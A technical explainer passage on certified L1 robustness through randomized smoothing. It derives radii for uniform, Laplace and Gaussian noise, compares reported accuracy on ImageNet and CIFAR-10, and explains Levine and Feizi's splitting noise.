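where the product runs over all pixel values. A value that the attacker leaves alone contributes a factor of 1. The number of pixels in the image therefore has no effect on V.

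An attacker with a fixed L1 budget wants the shared box to be as small as possible. Suppose the attacker changes two values by a and b, both positive. Their two edges contribute

(2λ − a)(2λ − b) = 4λ² − 2λ(a + b) + ab

to the volume. If the attacker puts the whole change a + b on the first value and leaves the second alone, the contribution is 2λ(2λ − a − b), which is smaller by exactly ab. Merging any two changes in this way shrinks the box, so the best attack puts the entire budget on one value. For any change with an L1 distance of at most 2λ, this gives

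V ≤ ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

Spreading the change over more values helps the defender only a little. With λ = 2 and an L1 distance of 1.6, changing one value removes 40% of the cube. Changing two values by 0.8 each removes 36%, and changing 408 values by one level (1/255) each removes 33%. For small budgets, products such as ab are negligible, so V is close to ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) however the attacker spreads the change.

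The worst attack in this example changes one pixel value by 1.6, which is impossible because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) uses this limit to certify larger radii.

### From the volume to the radius

After an attack of L1 size r, the top label still has at least p_A − r/(2λ) of the vote. It keeps its majority while this share is above 1/2, so the certified radius is r = 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

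For λ = 2 and p_A = 0.9, the cube has sides of length 4, so each unit of L1 distance can lower the top label's probability by at most 25 percentage points. This probability starts 40 points above one half, so the certified radius is 40/25 = 1.6. If p_A is estimated from 100,000 noisy copies, 90,000 of which get the top label, the lower confidence bound is about 0.897 and the radius falls to 1.59.

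The threshold classifier that proved the Laplace radius tight also proves the uniform radius tight. Suppose it returns the top label whenever the first noisy value is below x₁ + 1.6. That value is uniform between x₁ − 2 and x₁ + 2, so 90% of the noisy copies fall below the threshold. Raising the first pixel value by 1.6 moves the middle of this range to the threshold, so only half of the copies fall below it and the label loses its majority. No larger radius can therefore be certified from the noise distribution and p_A alone.

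Yang and colleagues give a second proof, which tracks how the vote changes as the input moves. When the cube slides a short distance s along one axis, it loses a slab of thickness s at the back and gains one at the front. Each slab holds a share s/(2λ) of the cube's volume, and the points in between are as likely as before. The other labels can therefore gain at most 1/(2λ) of the vote per unit of distance, whatever their current share, so the uniform radius is linear in p_A. Under Laplace noise the limit is proportional to their current share, so the radius contains a logarithm.

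### The Lipschitz form

Levine and Feizi restate the result slightly more generally. For any function f with values between 0 and 1, the average p(x) of f over the noisy copies of x is Lipschitz in L1 distance with constant 1/(2λ). Here f can be the base classifier's 0-or-1 vote for a label or the network's score for that label. Lee and colleagues' version covers only the distance at which the top label's share could fall to one half, while the Lipschitz form limits how much every label's average can rise or fall.

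The proof uses the same cubes. Points in the shared part contribute equally to p(x) and p(x + δ), so they cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The difference that remains is

V · (average of f over the part only around x − average of f over the part only around x + δ).

Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so the absolute value of the expression is at most V, which is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). If ‖δ‖₁ is 2λ or more, the Lipschitz bound holds trivially, because it allows a change of at least 1 and an average of f cannot change by more than 1.

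Suppose now that both p_A and p_B are known. An attack of size r lowers the top label's share by at most r/(2λ) and raises any other label's share by at most the same amount. Together these changes can close a gap of r/λ, which gives the radius

r = λ(p_A − p_B).

With p_B = 1 − p_A, this reduces to Lee and colleagues' formula. The radius is larger than theirs when the remaining votes are spread over several labels. At λ = 2, if the top label has 90% of the votes and the runner-up has 5%, the radius is 1.7 instead of 1.6. If the top label has 40% and the runner-up has 10%, the radius is 0.6, while the formula based on p_A alone certifies nothing.

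With uniform noise, the limits on the top label's and the runner-up's probabilities can both hold with equality at once. The worst classifier gives the top label the part of the cube that drops out under the perturbation and gives the runner-up the part that comes in, so the top label's probability falls by r/(2λ) and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. The radius λ(p_A − p_B) is therefore the largest that these two probabilities allow. With Laplace noise, the two limits could not hold with equality at once, which made PixelDP's radius too small.

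PixelDP's condition leads to the same radius. Uniform noise does not satisfy the strict definition of differential privacy for any finite ε, because some outputs are possible for one image and impossible for the other, but it satisfies the weaker definition with ε = 0 and a slack of τ = r/(2λ). With these values, PixelDP's condition for noise with slack, p_A > e^(2ε)·p_B + (1 + e^ε)·τ, becomes p_A > p_B + r/λ.

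The usual sampling procedure does not estimate p_B separately, so it does not benefit from this. Counting the votes exactly, as deterministic splitting noise allows, gives both probabilities.

### The ceiling at λ

Since p_A cannot exceed 1, the radius cannot exceed λ. This limit exists because the noise has bounded support. Even if the vote at x is unanimous, we know only how the base classifier labels the cube around x. If the attacker changes one value of x by λ, half of the noisy copies land outside that cube, where the classifier may give them all another label.

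Gaussian and Laplace noise have nonzero density everywhere, so only the number of samples limits the largest radius they can certify. With uniform noise, the radius cannot exceed λ. If all 100,000 samples get the same label, the certified radius is already more than 99.9% of λ, so knowing the exact probability of that label would add almost nothing.

The only way to certify a larger radius is to add stronger noise. The table gives the share of the vote that the top label needs, 1/2 + r/(2λ).

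| λ | σ | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 75% | 100% | impossible | impossible |
| 2 | 1.15 | 62.5% | 75% | 100% | impossible |
| 4 | 2.31 | 56.3% | 62.5% | 75% | 100% |
| 8 | 4.62 | 53.1% | 56.3% | 62.5% | 75% |

Doubling λ halves the margin that a given radius requires, but the network must classify images under twice as much noise. At λ = 4, the noise on each pixel value spans a range of 8, compared with a range of 1 for the pixel values. Levine and Feizi tested noise levels from σ = 0.15 to σ = 3.5, for which the ceiling on the certified radius rises from 0.26 to 6.1.

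Lee and colleagues introduced uniform noise as a warm-up example and called the resulting radius "inadequate" because of the ceiling. They did not test uniform noise. Their experiments use a discrete kind of noise suited to a different attacker, who may change a limited number of values by any amount. They kept the example's method of dividing space into regions of constant likelihood and then filling them in order of their likelihood ratio.

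The same proposition gives a radius for attacks that may change every value by up to r, and "inadequate" describes that radius well. The best attack shortens every edge of the shared box at once, so the radius is 2λ(1 − (1.5 − p_A)^(1/d)). For a CIFAR-10 image with λ = 2 and p_A = 0.9, this is about 0.0007, or a sixth of one pixel level.

The verdict was too harsh for L1 distance. The ceiling rises in proportion to λ, so whether it matters depends on how well networks classify images under strong uniform noise. In experiments by Yang and colleagues a year later, uniform noise gave the best L1 results.

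### Why the noise must be independent

The formula for V multiplies one factor per pixel value, which is valid only if the noise on each value is independent of the rest. Even if the noise is dependent, the noisy version of value i misses the shared interval with probability |δ_i|/(2λ). The probability that at least one value misses its interval is at most the sum of these, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), so a noisy copy of x lands in the shared box at least as often as the certificate requires.

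The proof also needs every point in the box to be equally likely under both images, because otherwise the votes there would not cancel. Adding independent uniform noise to each pixel value guarantees this by spreading each image's copies evenly over its whole cube. If every pixel value received the same random number instead, the copies of x would lie on a line through its cube, and those of x + δ would usually lie on a separate parallel line. A classifier could then tell the two images apart from a single noisy copy, however small the change, and no L1 radius would follow.

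The votes also cannot be counted exactly, because the noise on each value is independent. Even if that noise were limited to 1,020 levels (steps of 1/255 across a range of 4), a CIFAR-10 image would have 1,020^3,072 possible noisy copies. The certificate for uniform noise therefore relies on sampling and has the same small probability of error as the Gaussian and Laplace certificates.

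## Why uniform noise certifies more images than Laplace or Gaussian noise

When Yang and colleagues compared uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise in 2020, uniform noise certified far more images than either of the others, even though its certified radius cannot exceed λ and theirs have no such limit. Uniform noise gives a larger radius for the same vote unless the vote is nearly unanimous. Image networks also classify images with uniform noise more accurately than images with equally strong Gaussian or Laplace noise, and this higher accuracy seems to account for most of the gain.

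### The three radii at equal strength

If all three noises have standard deviation σ, then λ = √3·σ and b = σ/√2, and the certified L1 radii become

- 2√3·σ(p_A − 1/2) for uniform noise;
- σΦ⁻¹(p_A) for Gaussian noise;
- −(σ/√2)·ln(2(1 − p_A)) for Laplace noise.

| p_A | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35σ | 0.25σ | 0.16σ |
| 0.75 | 0.87σ | 0.67σ | 0.49σ |
| 0.9 | 1.39σ | 1.28σ | 1.14σ |
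| 0.99 | 1.70σ | 2.33σ | 2.77σ |

To certify a radius of σ, the top label needs 79% of the vote with uniform noise, 84% with Gaussian noise and 88% with Laplace noise. For a radius of σ/2, it needs 64%, 69% and 75%. The order reverses when the vote is very lopsided. The Gaussian radius overtakes the uniform one when the top label has about 93% of the vote, and the Laplace radius overtakes it at about 94%. Both keep growing as the top label's share approaches 100%, while the uniform radius can't exceed √3·σ, or about 1.73σ.

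Uniform noise certifies the most images in the upper rows because its density is low at the centre. When the vote is close to even, the worst-case threshold lies there, so a small shift moves a share of the vote proportional to the central density. That density is 0.29/σ for uniform, 0.40/σ for Gaussian and 0.71/σ for Laplace noise. Uniform noise has the lowest possible peak for a given σ, because a density of limited height must spread its total probability of 1 over some minimum width, and its standard deviation is smallest when it is flat.

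We cannot tell from the table which noise certifies more images, because the designer chooses σ. For an L1 radius of 2 at σ = 1.25, the top label needs 96% of the vote with uniform noise and about 95% with Gaussian or Laplace noise. At σ = 2, it needs 79% with uniform noise, 84% with Gaussian noise and 88% with Laplace noise. Stronger noise therefore favours the uniform certificate, but it also makes the images harder to classify. The number of images certified depends on how accurately real networks classify images under each noise, and the formulas cannot predict this.

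### One formula for independent noise

The three radii are cases of the theorem of Yang and colleagues on independent noise with a density proportional to e^(−φ(z)), where φ is convex and symmetric around zero. For such noise, called log-concave, the tight L1 radius is

r = CDF⁻¹(p_A),

where CDF(z) is the probability that the noise on one pixel value is at most z.

For uniform noise, CDF(z) = (z + λ)/(2λ), and setting this equal to p_A gives the radius z = 2λ(p_A − 1/2). The Laplace and Gaussian radii come from setting their CDFs equal to p_A in the same way. Because the uniform density drops to zero at its edges, the uniform case requires an extension of the theorem to densities with jumps, which Yang and colleagues also prove.

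The proof generalizes the ones for Laplace and uniform noise, which track how q, the combined share of all labels except the top one, changes as the input moves. If the input moves a short distance s along one axis, the density at a point whose noise on that axis is z changes by the factor 1 + s·φ′(z), to first order. The worst base classifier assigns the other labels to the points where this factor is largest. Because φ is convex, φ′ never decreases, so these are the points where z exceeds some threshold c. Their share starts at q = P(z > c), and the move raises it by s times the density at c.

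Raising q by s times the density at the threshold c lowers c by exactly s, so c falls as fast as the input moves, whatever the shape of the density. The threshold starts at CDF⁻¹(p_A) and reaches zero when the vote is even, so the input has to move a distance of CDF⁻¹(p_A) before the top label can lose its majority. Moving along several axes at once does not help the attacker, because the growth rate of q in a mixed direction is a weighted average of the rates along single axes.

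Laplace noise has the heaviest tails that the theorem allows, since its φ is a straight line on each side of zero. If the tails are heavier, as in Pareto noise, φ flattens out with distance, and the density grows fastest just to the right of the centre. The worst classifier then assigns the other labels to a strip next to the centre instead of to the far right, and the certified radius is smaller than CDF⁻¹(p_A). Heavier tails therefore help in this simple way only up to the Laplace distribution.

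### Why the noise should fill a cube

The theorem compares noises that act independently on each value, but Yang and colleagues also looked for the best shape among all kinds of noise, including dependent ones. They started with uniform noise over a region of fixed volume. If the input moves a short distance along one axis, the region moves with it, and for a convex region the newly covered volume is that distance times the area of the region's shadow along the axis. An attacker will choose the axis with the largest shadow. In two dimensions, a square of area 1 with its sides along the axes has a shadow of length 1, a disc of the same area has 1.13, and a square standing on its corner has 1.41. As the number of dimensions grows, the shadow of a cube of volume 1 still has area 1, but that of a ball of the same volume approaches √e, about 1.65, and that of an L1 ball approaches e, about 2.72.

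Yang and colleagues prove that no region beats the cube by using the fact that a region's largest shadow is at least as large as its average shadow over all axes. This average is a form of surface energy, and George Wulff described the shapes that minimize such energies in 1901, in his work on crystals. For L1 attacks, the minimizing shape is a cube. A cube has the same shadow along every axis, so its largest shadow equals its average and is smaller than the largest shadow of any other region with the same volume.

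A second theorem extends this to noise whose density varies. The level sets of a density are the surfaces on which it is constant. They are spheres for Gaussian noise, L1 spheres for Laplace noise, and cubes for any noise whose density depends only on the largest absolute value in the noise vector. Among sufficiently smooth, symmetric densities for which the region above each density level has a prescribed volume, the one with cube-shaped level sets minimizes the rate at which an attacker can change an evenly split vote. The theorem fixes these volumes rather than σ, but the three noises rank in the same order when σ is equal. An attacker can then change an evenly split vote 1.38 times as fast under Gaussian noise as under uniform noise, and 2.45 times as fast under Laplace noise.

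This optimality holds only for images that the smoothed classifier barely gets right, with p_A just above 1/2. The theorem gives no ranking for larger p_A, and the last row of the table above shows that the ranking reverses there at equal σ. Levine and Feizi cite the result as a theoretical justification for treating uniform noise as optimal among additive noises, and specify in a footnote that it concerns cube-shaped level sets in general. The evidence that uniform noise certifies more images over a whole test set is experimental.

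### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues trained a separate network for each type of noise and each value of σ, using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a Wide ResNet 40-2 for CIFAR-10. They trained each network on images with the same noise they later used to certify it. For certification, they used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and a failure probability of 0.001. At each radius, they reported the best certified accuracy among all values of σ.

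| L1 radius | ImageNet, Laplace | ImageNet, uniform | CIFAR-10, Laplace | CIFAR-10, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 55% | 61% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 49% | 39% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 46% | 24% | 51% |
| 2.0 | 26% | 42% | 16% | 43% |
| 2.5 | 22% | 37% | 11% | 33% |
| 3.0 | 19% | 33% | 7% | 27% |
| 3.5 | 17% | 28% | 4% | 22% |
| 4.0 | 14% | 25% | 3% | 18% |

Uniform noise certifies more images than Laplace or Gaussian noise at every radius on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it certifies about twice as many as Laplace noise at a radius of 1.5 and six times as many at 4.0. The Laplace baseline is fair at the noise levels tested. It uses the tight certificate of Teng, Lee and Yuan, and Yang and colleagues trained its networks on noisy images, which matched the results that Teng, Lee and Yuan got with adversarial training.

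Yang and colleagues show the Gaussian results only as a curve, which also lies well below the curve for uniform noise on both datasets. Gaussian noise certifies the same radius in L1 as in L2, so this curve also shows how much protection an ordinary L2 defence provides against L1 attacks.

No single network achieves all the certified accuracies in a column of the table. Under uniform noise, a network with σ = 0.5 cannot certify any radius above 0.87. Certifying a radius of 4.0 requires σ above 2.31, and the smallest tested value that large was 2.5. Someone who deploys a smoothed classifier has to choose one σ in advance, so at most radii its certified accuracy will be lower than the table shows.

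The range of σ also differed between noises. Yang and colleagues tested values up to 3.5 for cube-shaped noises but list values only up to 1.5 for the others, and their released Gaussian and Laplace models stop at 1.25. Under uniform noise, a radius of 3 or more requires σ above 1.73. The last three rows of the table therefore compare networks trained on uniform noise with networks trained on much weaker Laplace noise.

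This matters because certifying a large radius with weak noise requires a very large share of the vote. At σ = 1.5, a Laplace radius of 4 requires almost 99%. At σ = 3.5, it would require only 90%, and uniform noise would require 83%. Stronger Laplace noise might have narrowed the gap at large radii, but it probably would not have closed it, because uniform noise requires a smaller majority at σ = 3.5. The limited range is less of a concern at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, where uniform noise already leads by 7 to 20 percentage points.

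### Other noises with cube-shaped level sets

If the shape of the level sets explains uniform noise's advantage, other noises with cube-shaped level sets should do about as well. Yang and colleagues tested two such families on CIFAR-10. Let m be the largest absolute value in the noise vector. In one family the density falls exponentially with a power of m, and in the other it falls as a power law in m. After tuning, both roughly matched uniform noise but did not beat it. Exponential noise with L1-shaped level sets and Pareto noise on each pixel value did worse, and neither has cube-shaped level sets.

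The radius formulas show why the cube-shaped noises tie. Take the density proportional to e^(−m/s), where s is a scale. For an image with d values, its certified L1 radius is

r = 2ds(p_A − 1/2),

as long as p_A is at most 1 − 1/(2d). This is linear in p_A, just as it is for uniform noise. Matching σ sets s to about √3·σ/d, so the radius becomes almost exactly 2√3·σ(p_A − 1/2). For a CIFAR-10 image, the two differ by about 0.05%.

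In principle, this noise removes the ceiling on the radius because its density never drops to zero. When p_A exceeds 1 − 1/(2d), the radius includes a logarithm that grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. But on CIFAR-10 this requires p_A above 99.98%, and the logarithm is multiplied by s, which is less than a thousandth of σ. Even when all 100,000 samples agree, the radius is still about 1.73σ.

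In high dimensions, the largest absolute value in a noise vector hardly varies from one vector to the next, so nearly all the vectors lie close to the surface of one cube, whatever the formula for the density. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern for other shapes and concluded that noises concentrated near the same surface have similar certified radii. They also proved a limit on how well cube-shaped noise of a given spread can do when the vote is nearly even. Noises concentrated near the cube's surface come close to this limit, so there is little room for a better cube-shaped noise, at least for images with narrow majorities.

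### How much comes from easier training

The equal-σ table assumes that a label gets the same share of the vote under each noise, which is not true for modern image networks. Yang and colleagues separated the effect of the certificate from that of the network's accuracy by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiments with simpler networks.

One of these was a fully connected network with two hidden layers, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. At a given σ, its accuracy was identical under all three noises on both training and test images. Uniform noise still certified more images than the other two, but by a smaller margin than with the Wide ResNet. Since the accuracies were equal, uniform noise's larger radius probably explains the remaining lead.

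AlexNet, an older convolutional network, was much more accurate under uniform noise than under Gaussian or Laplace noise of the same strength, and the difference was even larger for the Wide ResNet. Yang and colleagues infer that some of the improvement comes from the larger radius, but much more comes from how well the network learns to classify noisy images.

They also compared Wide ResNets that had reached the same accuracy on noisy training images. At an L1 radius of 0.25, the networks with uniform noise certified clearly more images, except where training accuracy was close to 100%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the certificate, because a network reaches a given accuracy at a higher σ under uniform noise, and a higher σ gives a larger radius for the same vote.

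To find out why uniform noise is easier to learn, Yang and colleagues used a fixed rotation of the space of images, which replaces each value with a mixture of others. When they rotated the images and added unrotated noise, the accuracy advantage of uniform noise shrank but remained. It disappeared when they rotated the noise instead of the images. They compared only accuracy because the certificates do not apply in these experiments.

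The second result is easy to understand if the rotation mixes many values. Each pixel then receives a sum of many small independent contributions, which is close to Gaussian whether the original noise was uniform, Laplace or Gaussian, so the network receives nearly the same noise in all three cases. The first result suggests that the structure of images matters too. Yang and colleagues describe the advantage as an interaction between the noise, the data and the convolutional layers, but do not identify a mechanism.

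Uniform noise may help because it has sharp edges, so the original pixel value always lies within λ of the noisy value. Neighbouring pixels often have nearly the same value, so the largest and smallest noisy values in a patch can give a more precise estimate of that value than an average can. A convolutional network could learn to use this. It would lose the benefit when rotated noise no longer has sharp edges, and some of it when rotated images no longer have similar neighbours. This explanation would fit both results, but the experiments do not test it directly.

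Networks also adapt to the type of noise they are trained on. At σ = 0.5, Yang and colleagues trained each network on one type of noise and tested it on others, and every network was most accurate on the type it was trained on. A designer therefore can't train on an easy noise and then certify with one that has a better formula.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for networks trained only on clean images, for which ordinary smoothing certifies little. The method estimates p_A from a linear approximation of the network around the image, instead of running the network on thousands of noisy copies. The estimate therefore describes the approximation rather than the network's own votes on noisy copies.

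### Stability training and additional data

The uniform results in the table above come from the simplest training method, noise augmentation. Write s_y(x) for the score, between 0 and 1, that the network gives the correct label y. Noise augmentation minimizes

−ln s_y(x + ε),

which penalizes the network for a low score on the correct label of a noisy image. Yang and colleagues then retrained their best models with stability training, which Li and colleagues had used with Gaussian noise. It minimizes

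−ln s_y(x) + 6·KL(s(x) ‖ s(x + ε)),

where s(x) is the full list of scores and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the second list differs from the first. The first term teaches the network to label the clean image correctly, and the second is the penalty for scoring the noisy copy differently. This suits certification, because a large radius requires the noisy copies of an image to agree with one another.

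For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues combined stability training with two ways of using more data. In semi-supervised training, the network also learned from 500,000 additional small photographs labeled by another network trained on CIFAR-10. In pre-training, the network learned to classify a shrunken version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes. The researchers then replaced its last layer and continued training on CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate.

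| Training with uniform noise | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 | r = 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, noise augmentation | 55% | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| ImageNet, stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 43% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, noise augmentation | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 39% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, stability and semi-supervised training | 74% | 63% | 48% | 38% | 31% |
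| CIFAR-10, stability training and pre-training | 74% | 62% | 48% | 40% | 33% |

Stability training helps most at large radii. On ImageNet, it adds 5 percentage points at a radius of 0.5 and 14 at 4.0. On CIFAR-10, it adds nothing at 0.5 but 10 points at 4.0. Large radii require strong noise, and the network's predictions are least consistent under strong noise. The additional data helps mainly at the two ends of the range, adding 4 points at 0.5 and up to 5 at 4.0, but only 1 at 2.0.

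Yang and colleagues also tried training on the average of the scores over several noisy copies, which is closer to what the smoothed classifier does. This was slower and gave no better results.

Yang and colleagues report in their introduction an advantage of more than 30 percentage points over earlier work on CIFAR-10 at radii of 1.5 and above, but that figure includes stability training and additional data. At a radius of 1.5, certified accuracy rises from 24% with Laplace noise to 55% with uniform noise, stability training and pre-training. Switching to uniform noise accounts for 27 of these 31 points, and stability training and pre-training add 2 each. At a radius of 4.0, the total gain is 30 points, with 15 from the switch, 10 from stability training and 5 from pre-training.

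On ImageNet at a radius of 4.0, switching from Laplace to uniform noise raises certified accuracy from 14% to 25%. Adding stability training raises it to 39%, a larger gain than the switch in noise. The published table reports stability training only for uniform noise, and Laplace networks might have gained from it too, so the fair comparison between the two noises is 25% against 14%.

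## Splitting noise: cutting the pixel range instead of adding to it

The certificate for uniform noise requires independent noise on every pixel value, which rules out an exact count of the votes. In 2021, Levine and Feizi removed this requirement with splitting noise (SSN). For each pixel, SSN cuts the range from 0 to 1 at a random point and replaces the value with the centre of the piece that contains it. The certified radius has the same formula as for uniform noise, but the cuts for different pixels may depend on one another in any way. Networks also perform better under strong splitting noise than under equally strong uniform noise.

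### One pixel under several cuts

Take λ of at least 0.5. For each pixel value x_i, draw a cut s_i uniformly from 0 to 2λ. A cut below 1 divides the range into a lower piece, from 0 to s_i, and an upper piece, from s_i to 1. The noisy value x̃_i is

- s_i/2, if s_i is below 1 and x_i is at most s_i;
- (s_i + 1)/2, if x_i is above s_i;
- 1/2, if s_i is 1 or more, because the whole range is then a single piece.

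The table shows what happens to pixel values of 0.3 and 0.4 when λ = 1, so cuts fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| Cut | Pieces | 0.3 becomes | 0.4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.35 | 0 to 0.35, 0.35 to 1 | 0.175 | 0.675 |
| 0.6 | 0 to 0.6, 0.6 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 to 0.9, 0.9 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1.4 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The noisy value can be far from the original. Depending on the cut, an original value of 0.3 can become anything from 0.15 to 0.65. The noisy value is best understood as the result of comparing the original with the cut. For example, a noisy value of 0.3 can only come from a cut at 0.6 and an original value of at most 0.6, while a noisy value of 0.675 can only come from a cut at 0.35 and an original value above 0.35. From each noisy pixel, we can therefore learn only where the cut was and which side of it the original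 value was on. If the noisy value is exactly 1/2, we learn nothing about the original.

The mean noisy value over all cuts is 1/2 + (x_i − 1/2)/(4λ), so brighter pixels stay brighter on average, but the contrast shrinks as λ grows.

A cut falls inside the pixel range with probability 1/(2λ), where λ is the noise parameter. Every pixel gets a cut at λ = 0.5, half of them do at λ = 1, and one in eight does at λ = 4. Published results for splitting noise also give a σ, equal to λ/√3, but only to match it with uniform noise. The noisy values stay between 0 and 1 however large σ is.

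Unlike additive noise, splitting noise needs a bounded range to cut. This is a minor restriction for images, and data with other bounds can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

### Repeated cuts for weaker noise

When λ is below 0.5, Levine and Feizi cut the pixel range at s_i, s_i + 2λ, s_i + 4λ and so on up to the end of the range. With only the first cut, which lies between 0 and 2λ, the network would lose all detail in the brighter pixels. At λ = 0.2, for example, that cut would never lie above 0.4, so it could never separate a pixel value of 0.5 from one of 0.9.

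Let k be (x_i − s_i)/(2λ), rounded up to a whole number. The piece that contains x_i then runs from

max(s_i + 2λ(k − 1), 0) to min(s_i + 2λk, 1),

and the noisy value is its centre. With λ = 0.2 and s_i = 0.1, the cuts are at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A pixel value of 0.3 stays at 0.3, and 0.6 becomes 0.7. With s_i = 0.25 the cuts are at 0.25 and 0.65, and both values become 0.45.

The same formula covers λ of 0.5 or more, because the additional cuts then fall at or beyond the end of the range. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, restate the method in this form, with "dividers" that sort pixel values into "bins". They pass both ends of the bin to the network instead of its centre. This makes no difference when the spacing of the cuts is fixed, but it matters in that paper because the spacing is random.

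### The proof

When the original image x and the attacked image x + δ receive the same cuts, the noisy value of pixel i differs between them only if a cut falls between x_i and x_i + δ_i. Of the cuts in the table above, only 0.35 lies between 0.3 and 0.4, so only it gives the two values different replacements.

Cuts are uniform over a length of 2λ, and the gap between the two pixel values has length |δ_i|. So a cut separates them with probability

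|δ_i|/(2λ).

This also holds for repeated cuts, which form a grid with spacing 2λ and a random offset. If the gap is wider than 2λ, some cut always separates the two values, and the expression is above 1, so it is still a valid upper bound on the probability of separation.

The two noisy images are identical unless a cut separates at least one pixel. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

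P(the noisy images differ) ≤ Σ|δ_i|/(2λ) = ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

As before, let f be the base classifier's vote or score for some label, and let p be its average, now over all cuts. When the two noisy images are identical, f has the same value on both, so these cuts contribute nothing to p(x) − p(x + δ). When they differ, f can change by at most 1. Therefore

|p(x) − p(x + δ)| ≤ ‖δ‖₁/(2λ),

and p is Lipschitz in L1 distance with constant 1/(2λ), just as it is under uniform noise. The certified radius is again λ(p_A − p_B), or 2λ(p_A − 1/2) when only p_A is known.

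The proof does not use independence between pixels. Each cut must be uniform between 0 and 2λ on its own, but the union bound holds for any joint distribution of the cuts, so all pixels could even share a single cut. The only requirement on the joint distribution is that it be fixed in advance and the same for every image, since the proof applies the same cuts to both images.

How loose the union bound is depends on how the cuts are related. For example, if λ = 2 and an attacker raises two pixel values from 0.1 to 0.9, each pixel's cut falls between its old and new values with probability 20%, so the bound on the probability that the noisy images differ is 40%. With independent cuts, they differ in 36% of draws, as with the overlapping cubes of uniform noise. With one shared cut, they differ in 20%, because any cut that separates the old and new values of one pixel also does so for the other.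 If the second cut always lies at a distance of 2 from the first, no draw separates the values of both pixels, and the images differ in 40% of draws. The certificate is valid in all three cases.

Additive noise allows no such argument, because two images that receive the same noise vector always differ afterwards, by exactly δ.

### Is the certificate tight?

The Lipschitz constant of 1/(2λ) cannot be improved. For λ of at least 0.5, one base classifier that reaches it returns a label exactly when the first pixel's noisy value is above 1/2. If the first pixel is 0, the classifier never returns the label. If an attacker raises that pixel to 1, the classifier returns the label whenever the pixel's cut falls inside the pixel range, which has probability 1/(2λ). An L1 change of 1 therefore moves the vote by 1/(2λ), however the cuts for different pixels are related.

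But the radius that follows from this constant is not always the largest possible one, as Levine and Feizi show with a single cut shared by all pixels. At λ = 2, the cut misses the pixel range in 75% of draws, and the base classifier then receives the same uniformly grey image for every input. Suppose a label has 80% of the vote. Draws in which the cut falls inside the range supply at most 25 percentage points, so the label must be the one that the classifier gives to the grey image. That label has at least 75% of the vote for every possible input, so no attack can change the prediction, yet the formula certifies a radius of only 1.2. A valid certificate can also belong to a useless classifier, since this one returns the same label for every input.

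### How splitting noise matches uniform noise

Pixel by pixel, splitting noise and uniform noise are closely related, and away from the ends of the range they are the same. Rounding a number to a grid with a random offset has the same effect as adding uniform noise to it. This rounding is usually called *dithered quantization*, and according to *Algorithms for the Communication of Samples* (2021), L. G. Roberts considered it for compressing greyscale images as early as 1962. Repeated cuts round a pixel value in this way, to the centre of a piece of width 2λ. For a pixel value of 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the noisy value is uniform between 0.3 and 0.7, just as if one had added uniform noise between −0.2 and 0.2.

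Near 0 and 1, the pieces are cut short and the match is less direct. When λ is 0.5 or more, this affects every pixel. Levine and Feizi compare the two noises by dividing the draws into three cases. The table shows this comparison for a pixel value of 0.3 with λ = 2.

| Share of draws | Uniform noise | Splitting noise | What the noisy value reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | −1.7 to −1 | 0.15 to 0.5 | an upper limit on the pixel value |
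| 75% | −1 to 2 | exactly 0.5 | nothing |
| 7.5% | 2 to 2.3 | 0.5 to 0.65 | a lower limit on the pixel value |

For a general pixel value x_i, the shares are (1 − x_i)/(2λ), (2λ − 1)/(2λ) and x_i/(2λ) under both noises. A simple function g turns a pixel value z with uniform noise into one with splitting noise:

- g(z) = (z + λ)/2, if z is below 1 − λ;
- g(z) = 1/2, if z is between 1 − λ and λ;
- g(z) = (z − λ + 1)/2, if z is above λ.

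At λ = 0.5 the middle case disappears and g(z) is z/2 + 1/4 throughout, so splitting noise is uniform noise on an image with half the contrast.

The conversion also works in reverse, by replacing each noisy value of exactly 1/2 with a random number between 1 − λ and λ and inverting g in the other two cases. So if the cuts are independent, an ideal classifier could do equally well with either noise, and the certificates have the same formula. Any difference in results must come from what real networks learn.

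### The no-information value

Under uniform noise, any noisy value between 1 − λ and λ is equally likely whatever the original pixel value between 0 and 1. Such a value carries no information about the pixel, so the network has to learn to ignore it. At λ = 1.5, this band runs from −0.5 to 1.5, which includes the whole range of ordinary pixel values. Splitting noise represents all these cases by the single value 1/2, so the network has to learn to ignore only that value.

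The band contains a larger share of the noisy values as the noise gets stronger. At σ = 3.5, λ is about 6.06 and 92% of noisy values carry no information. In an average noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, only about 250 of the 3,072 values are informative. Splitting noise sets the other 2,800 or so to exactly 1/2, while uniform noise scatters them between −5.06 and 6.06, with the informative values just outside either end of that band.

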